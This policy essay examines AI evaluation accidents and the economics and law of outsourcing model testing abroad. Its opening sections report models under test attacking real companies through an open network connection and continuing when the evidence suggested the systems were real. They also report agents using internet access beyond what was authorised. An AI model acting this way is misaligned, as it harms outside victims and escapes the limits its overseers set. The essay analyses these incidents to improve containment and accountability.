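Google treated the episode as a success. Its vice-president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said in Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* that the model had stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

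In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything was a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the episodes with altered evidence and changed its view. Mythos 5, the model behind the published software, mostly continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

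Anthropic's later view is more convincing than Irregular's, mainly because it is based on experiments and Anthropic had good reason to prefer the earlier one. Irregular's argument is mostly about what models can do, which does not explain why some stopped and others continued. But Anthropic's experiments also make the cases where models stopped less reassuring. One of its models stopped by itself, but in most reruns from the same point it continued the attack. Google's three cases may also have involved some luck, and Google has published no comparable experiments.

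None of this excuses leaving the network connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection allowed the models to cause damage, and the severity depended on what they did.

### Whether closer checks would have caught it

Random checks would probably have missed all six bad runs among the 141,006. A reviewer who read 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing even one bad run, and an even chance would have required reading 11%, or more than 15,000 runs. Irregular says that the behaviour usually appeared late, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary security software helps little because nearly everything in these tests looks like an attack.

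Testing the network before each evaluation would have taken much less effort, requiring only a program inside the simulation that tries to reach the outside world and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Tight deadlines may have discouraged such checks, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. A developer that wants thorough containment should probably allow more time.

Similar things happened at home, so the border does not explain the fault. In late July, agents that Britain's AISI was testing used internet access in ways it had not authorised. OpenAI reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents access so that they could download tools, but had not told them clearly what they could use it for. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That is far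 better than the problem going unnoticed for months, although AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. In California, METR (2026) reported a different kind of lapse. In March, an app that one of its researchers was running was open to the internet for several days, which let someone steal a key to METR's account for public AI models.

Distance matters more in the investigation afterwards. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. That agreement binds Anthropic, so METR would still need Irregular's cooperation to examine records in Tel Aviv. Irregular's own statement is no substitute for those records. A critic named Woodward complained in The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", since it gives no dates and no measure outsiders could use to verify improvements.

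Irregular has not suffered much commercially either. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. Nevo has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because very few organisations can do this work, and a developer that left might have to wait for a replacement. Buyers therefore can't rely on reputation alone to keep a foreign evaluator careful.

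### Contracts and insurance

An evaluator's test can harm an outsider, as Irregular's did. A mistaken report can also lead people to trust a dangerous model, and the law gives them less protection against that. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditor normally owes no duty of care to investors who rely on the company's published accounts. An evaluator would probably owe no such duty to a foreign government that relied on an evaluation written for a developer.

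The contract between the developer and the evaluator determines how they share the cost of an accident. Irregular's contracts are private, but business contracts commonly limit what a supplier has to pay, often to about a year's fees. If a victim loses $12 million, the developer compensates it in full, and the contract limits the evaluator's share to $2 million, the developer bears the other $10 million. Such a limit may be sensible when the developer is enormous and the evaluator has 35 employees, because unlimited liability would drive small evaluators out of the market, but it means the developer should check the network itself.

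The victims are not parties to the contract, so its limits do not normally bind them. But they have no right to see it, and it may be the only record of who was supposed to turn off internet access.

Insurance could cover some of the cost, but the amount could depend on how the dispute over one fault or several is resolved, because many liability policies treat losses with a common cause as a single claim. Suppose a hypothetical policy pays up to $5 million a claim and $15 million a year, after the evaluator has paid the first $250,000 of each claim. If four victims lose $3 million each, the insurer pays $11 million if the losses count as four claims, but $5 million if they count as one. An evaluator that publicly insists on a single underlying issue could therefore reduce its own insurance payout.

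A policy may also exclude the loss altogether. Since January 2026, standard wording for American general liability insurance has included optional exclusions for generative AI. Other policies cover only losses in certain countries, which is a serious limitation for a test that can reach any computer on the internet. Before hiring a foreign evaluator, a developer should ask to see the policy and check at least whether it covers harm that a model does by itself, whether it applies worldwide, and how it groups related claims.

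### Who has to be told

Mercer (2026) points out that no law required developers to re-examine their past tests as Anthropic did. Several reporting rules might apply once someone discovers an incident, but each has gaps.

| Rule | Who reports, and when | Why it might miss a testing accident |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | An organisation that loses control of personal data, within 72 hours of learning of it | The victim may not know until the developer tells it |
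| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Meta did not sign, and the breach may not count as serious |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, within 15 days | It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, within 72 hours | It takes effect only in January 2027 |

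The AI rules in the table place their duties on the developer. A foreign evaluator that finds the fault first has to tell its client only if their contract requires it, and it may have no duty to tell its other clients. Its confidentiality agreements could discourage it from warning them. Irregular still told OpenAI two days after it heard from Anthropic, which shows that a quick warning is practical. Contracts could require evaluators to warn every client that used the same environment within, say, 48 hours, without naming the client that found the problem.

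Google's silence is harder to judge. Google says it told the three organisations and the authorities, who most needed to know, and the fault had been public since July. But other evaluators could have learned from its experience, and outsiders counting incidents had a misleading total for seven weeks. A mandatory confidential register for developers and evaluators in several countries would serve most of the purposes of a public announcement.

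Politicians have so far questioned the developers. On 7 August the American senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, asking when it had notified the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and how Irregular's test environment was designed. She also called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Writing to Meta was sensible because Congress can compel an American company to answer far more easily than a foreign one, but Meta may know only what Irregular has told it.

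### The law where the victims are

Criminal law offers the victims very little. Computer-crime laws, including the American and British ones, generally require a person who meant to gain access or knew it was unauthorised, and according to the companies there was no such person.

A civil claim for carelessness is more promising, but a court would have to decide which country's law applies. Courts in the EU generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, wherever the defendant is based. A French company whose systems a model entered could therefore rely on French law against either Irregular or the developer. The 15 systems that ran the harmful software could fall under several countries' laws. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to identify the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which countries' laws those are.

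Victims may also be unable to recover their losses because English and American courts often refuse claims for carelessness that caused only financial loss, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as financial loss. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and do not require proof of carelessness, but they compensate only individuals and apply only to products that have reached the market. They would therefore not compensate a company whose systems an unreleased model had entered.

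A European scandal over breast implants shows how much patients' chances of compensation can differ between countries. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse secretly used industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from a certifier. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent. The manufacturer's insurance covered only operations performed in France, and in 2020 the EU court held that a German patient could not use the EU's ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit.

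People harmed during an AI test could be worse off than the implant victims because EU law set out duties for TÜV Rheinland but sets out none for Irregular. However, the implant maker went bankrupt, while the AI developers are among the richest companies in the world and can better afford compensation. A developer could spare victims most of these difficulties by promising to compensate anyone its model harms during a test, regardless of who ran it, and to accept claims in the victim's own courts. It could then recover what it can from the evaluator.

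## What buying abroad does to a country's own testing capacity

Irregular kept its clients after its accidents, probably in part because very few other companies could do the work. A government that depends on foreign evaluators may end up with as few alternatives as those clients had, and each year of buying abroad could make it harder to stop. There is an economic argument for buying abroad anyway, and another for keeping some of the skill at home.

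### Specialisation and learning by doing

The case for buying abroad rests on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. Suppose two countries each need a cyber evaluation tailored to their own networks and a biological evaluation tailored to their own laboratories. The invented figures below are months of specialist labour.

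| | Cyber evaluation | Biological evaluation | Total without trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Country B | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Country A is faster at both cyber and biological evaluations. But if A does both cyber evaluations and B does both biological ones, A spends 60 months and B spends 100, so each saves 10 months. The saving is much larger when one country can copy a test from another, as with the Zero Energy range.

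These gains depend on each country being able to tell whether the other has done a good job, and on each delivering when the other needs it, including in a crisis. They also depend on the labour figures staying roughly the same whatever the two countries decide to do, but learning by doing could change those figures. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build a plane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. Nobody has measured this for AI testing, but if it followed the same pattern, A's sixteenth cyber evaluation would take 30 × 0.8⁴, or about 12 months. B, which had done none, would still need 60. The ratio would have grown from 2:1 to almost 5:1, and each year B's finance ministry would see a stronger case for buying abroad.

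For most goods, B has no reason to worry about this, because people who have forgotten how to build aircraft can still tell whether a plane flies. But an AI evaluation is a credence good, so the buyer can't judge it by using it, and most of the ability to judge one comes from having built and run others. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal similarly argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows, and that doing its own research helps it keep that ability. An official who had built a range might have asked about Zero Energy's faulty router setting even if AISI had not disclosed it.

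Losing this skill can also make foreign evaluators less honest. In the earlier example, an adverse report cost the evaluator an expected $600,000, and being caught in a false report cost it $6 million. If the buyer's specialists would catch a false report 12% of the time, lying costs $720,000 on average, so an honest report is cheaper. If those specialists leave and the chance falls to 8%, lying costs only $480,000 on average, which gives the evaluator a reason to lie even though nothing has changed in its own country.

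In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues ask whether a public body could detect that a test did not work, and how long that would take. They ask this about developers and contractors whose interests differ from the public's, but the question applies just as well to a supplier abroad.

Still, judging an evaluation takes much less work than producing one. A small team can read logs, rerun a sample of someone else's tests and build one modest test of its own each year. The learning argument is therefore a good reason for a country to keep some testing capacity, but not to do all its testing itself.

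### Where protecting local firms fails

A government might respond by reserving work for local firms until they catch up. John Stuart Mill accepted temporary protection for a new industry if it could later survive without help. Officials would have trouble telling whether AI testing firms had caught up, because a protected evaluator could write thin reports for ten years without anyone noticing, while a protected carmaker's lack of progress would show in its cars. Evaluators learn very little from practice unless someone finds out which of their conclusions were wrong, and a firm with a guaranteed customer has few reasons to check.

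Protection also can't give local firms the practice they most need. The Australian government could reserve its own contracts for Australian companies, but it could not make OpenAI show them an unreleased model. Local firms would mostly test public and open-weight models, which is useful experience but leaves out the tests that a country is most likely to lose access to in a dispute.

Skilled people are the scarcest input, and protecting local firms from foreign competition does not create more of them. If contracts were reserved for local firms, those firms would bid against each other for the same few people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, said a shortage of talent rather than money was holding the organisation back. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance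 roadmap* (2025), smaller companies report trouble attracting and keeping suitable staff, and auditors mostly learn in-house because outside training is expensive and often impractical.

Training and feedback would help more. The British government has promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to define the skills the work requires. Progress has been slow. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* described the sector as still having no agreed competency framework and no professional body. A cheaper measure would be to give local evaluators models with known faults, as Anthropic did with four teams in 2025, and tell them afterwards what they missed.

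### Who has the people and the money

AISI is well funded by government standards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million, and says its American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would receive about $10 million in 2026. The 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British science ministry, gives a figure for a clear period, £240 million over the four years to March 2030. That averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, eight times the American figure.

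| Evaluator | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 100 in total (The New York Times), or more than 100 technical staff (AISI) | £240 million over four years |
| CAISI | – | About $10 million in 2026 |
| METR | About 35 | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
| Irregular | About 50 | $80 million of investment in 2025 |

The higher count of technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the institute's own figure. The money column mixes budgets, donations and investment, so it is only a rough guide to what each organization can spend in a year. METR's commitments, for instance, may cover several years.

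An evaluator's funding can grow faster than its staff, as METR's finances show. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR then raised about $71 million in six months. But six of its roughly 35 people now work inside Anthropic, and others have to cover OpenAI, Google and Meta.

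Pay makes it harder for governments to build their own testing capacity. Most AISI staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, while METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. AISI has hired well anyway, partly because some people accept a lower salary for what The New York Times calls a "tour of duty" in government. A country without AISI's reputation would probably find it harder to hire. It would also lose some of the people it trained to AI developers, which pay far more than AISI or METR.

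### Britain's assurance industry

Britain's commercial AI assurance industry is much larger than AISI, but most of it does different work. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms that sell AI assurance in Britain, with an estimated 12,572 employees and a contribution of £1.01 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and they contributed £0.36 billion. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified companies and 33 had developed assurance for their own use. Much of what the firms sell is advice, training and help with internal procedures. In a survey for the same study, only 35% of respondents in British industry were familiar with red-teaming.

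Cavanaugh and Camilleri attribute a similar number of jobs, 12,500, to the organisations that grew up around AISI and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, such as Apollo and Faculty. DSIT's count covers a much wider range of work. A consultant who helps a bank write an AI policy could not replace a foreign team that tests whether a model can design a pathogen.

The forecasts for the industry also vary a good deal.

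| Value a year | By | Who made or published the forecast | Condition | Growth needed from £1.01 billion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | 2035 | Frontier Economics, for DSIT | Growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years | About 18% a year |
| Over £18.8 billion | 2035 | Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, in her foreword to the roadmap | Britain removes barriers to widespread AI adoption | About 30% a year |
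| Nearly £20 billion | 2030 | Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who attribute it to the roadmap | "The right interventions" | Over 60% a year |

The date in the last row looks like a mistake, because the roadmap gives 2035. The first forecast is the easiest to assess, because Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the forecast extends recent growth and assumes many of today's barriers remain. Clark's foreword does not name the forecaster behind the higher number. None of the three forecasts measures how many people in Britain could test an advanced model without foreign help.

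### Build, buy or share

A country can employ its own testers, pay outsiders, or share the work with allies. Most will do some of each, but the three differ in what happens when something goes wrong.

| | Build | Buy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High and permanent; perhaps $5 million a year for each line of work, judging by METR's figures | Low for occasional work, but rising as more buyers want the same people | Low per country once a test exists, plus legal and security costs |
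| Speed | Slow, because hiring comes first | Fast if the supplier has free staff and already has access | Very fast for open software, slow for classified tests |
| Dependence | On developers, for access to models | On developers, the supplier and the supplier's government | On developers and allies |
| Surge capacity | Staff are on hand, but there are only so many | The country competes with every other buyer | Allies can lend staff, unless they face the same emergency |

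The best-known agreement to buy testing is between CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and Scale AI, a San Francisco data company. They agreed to develop tests jointly. Developers could then have Scale AI test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with institutes in several countries. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, a "costly and time-consuming project" that was unlikely to keep up with demand. The argument is fair for an institute with $10 million a year, although Scale AI had a commercial interest in making it.

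Developing tests jointly should preserve more skill than buying finished reports, because officials take part in the design. But under the agreement the government still depended on its supplier, Scale. In June 2025 Meta, whose models Scale might be asked to test, bought 49% of the company and hired its founder. The partnership does not seem to have been especially quick either, since its first benchmark, the private chemistry test, apparently appeared only in 2026. The EU's €9 million tender is another attempt to buy expertise, and the European AI Office also pays METR to help it develop methods for assessing loss of control.

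Shared software has worked better so far. AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for writing and running evaluations, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR has released Hawk, its system for running evaluations on a very large scale, and that at least one government unit uses it. A new institute can therefore skip months of basic engineering and hire people who already know the tools. Because the code is open, an institute could keep using its copy even if Britain or METR stopped supporting it, though it would have to fix bugs itself. An undetected bug could also distort results in every country that uses the software.

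An emergency investigation can require few people. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI analysing roughly 1,300 transcripts. A small country could plausibly employ three such people, but would find it much harder to employ three who already knew how OpenAI's agents worked and whom OpenAI would let in within days. If two developers had serious incidents in the same week, even METR might struggle to staff both investigations.

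A reserve team of ten specialists, at the $20,000 a month each assumed earlier, would cost $2.4 million a year. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a foreign supplier drops out, and that having the team would shorten the resulting gap in testing from 18 months to six. The team would then prevent an average of 2.4 months without testing per year (0.2 × 12), so it is worth its cost if a month without trustworthy tests costs the country more than $1 million. A country that runs hospitals or power stations with AI would easily lose more than that, but one that mostly uses chatbots in offices might not.

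### Singapore and Australia

Singapore has a small institute and no leading developer. It has sensibly concentrated its red-teaming challenges and joint tests on Asian languages and local norms, which larger institutes can't easily cover. In February 2025 its AI Verify Foundation started a pilot that pairs assurance providers with organisations that use generative AI in their products. A bank or hospital can let a tester examine its chatbot without asking a developer for an unreleased model, so local evaluators get regular practice without needing a foreign government's approval.

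This gives Singapore something to trade. An American developer that wants to sell in Southeast Asia needs tests in Malay and Thai, and Google has already let Singapore's institute test a commercial model with private questions. But its testers would still have lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 along with everyone else, and Singapore may need an American licence for the chips to run a large open-weight model itself. Even a well-chosen specialism would not help it find out quickly whether a new model can attack its banks.

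Australia is starting later and with help. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like bodies in ten other countries, many of which Britain has helped. For these countries, learning from AISI may at first look much like buying from it. The difference will show in a few years, when their own staff will either be able to run and criticise a test or still depend on British reports.

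### Four policies when access stops

If a country loses access to a foreign tester, its own testers can fill the gap, but they can't replace a foreign model. In September 2026, AISI had about 100 staff and plenty of money, but still could not examine Mythos 5.1 before its release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want domestic firms to do the most critical work, which they call sovereign assurance. AISI would help set the requirements, and UKAS, the national accreditation service, would certify firms that met them. Government buyers would then have a list of suppliers for uses such as critical infrastructure. The best argument for this is that testing an electricity grid's AI reveals how to attack the grid, and a foreign court or intelligence service might obtain the results. The policy also still works fairly well when access stops, because the grid operator can let a local firm test the system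 it already runs. If that system relied on an American model that Washington had just switched off, as happened in June, losing the model would be a more serious problem for the operator than testing.

The practical difficulty is certification. In 2025 the British government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and that relevant standards were few and narrow. The government would also have to decide which firms count as domestic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Faculty as part of the British ecosystem, but Faculty now belongs to Accenture, whose parent company is Irish.

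In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Marta Granados Hernández proposes that Britain test models on behalf of other countries. She argues that competing national tests would confuse companies, and that Britain's AISI is the best place for an independent review. AISI has examined more than 30 advanced models and publishes much of its method. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States and has good relations with the EU.

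This proposal is vulnerable to a loss of access. If 20 countries relied on AISI, one American request to withhold models would leave all 20 without a test. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, tells Granados Hernández that its partnership with the American government is "very robust", which looks optimistic after September. Testing can also stop for reasons other than politics, as when AISI's own accident interrupted its riskiest cyber tests for weeks. Twenty client governments would have more bargaining power in Washington than Britain has alone, but Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

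Thurnherr and colleagues favour a competitive market of evaluators in the long run, partly because a public institute could lose its funding and become a "single point of failure". To help new evaluators enter, governments could accredit them, negotiate access to models on their behalf and perhaps take on some of their legal liability for a few years. Competition would reward good work, and a buyer that lost one supplier could turn to another.

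Private money has so far gone most readily to testing performance rather than safety. LMArena (2026), an American company that measures how well models perform for ordinary users, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It says its annualised revenue from usage passed $30 million within four months of launching its paid service. Its customers pay because better performance sells. Frontier Economics identified two market barriers to safety testing: much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it, and buyers struggle to judge quality. Accreditation might help with quality, but it would not fund tests that nobody wants to buy. Having many suppliers would not help either if an export order excluded all the foreign ones at once. American firms would still have access, but foreign governments would have to hope that those firms could share their findings.

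Under allied sharing, public institutes in different countries would divide the work. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers could take on the tests that need the most access, and might run critical tests for other institutes. Each country would still do some of its own testing, so it would keep more of its ability to judge the rest than if it bought reports. But the United States would get the most important tests, and it is also the country most able to withhold the models.

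Allies could reduce that risk by ensuring at least two countries can run every shared test. If each country is unavailable 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are unavailable only 1% of the time. For private American models, the reasons for being unavailable would often be related, so a second country would help much less. It would help a great deal with open-weight models and systems already in use, and after accidents like AISI's. The countries could also practise for one week a year, when the institute that normally leads on a test would refuse to answer questions while the others tried to run it without help.
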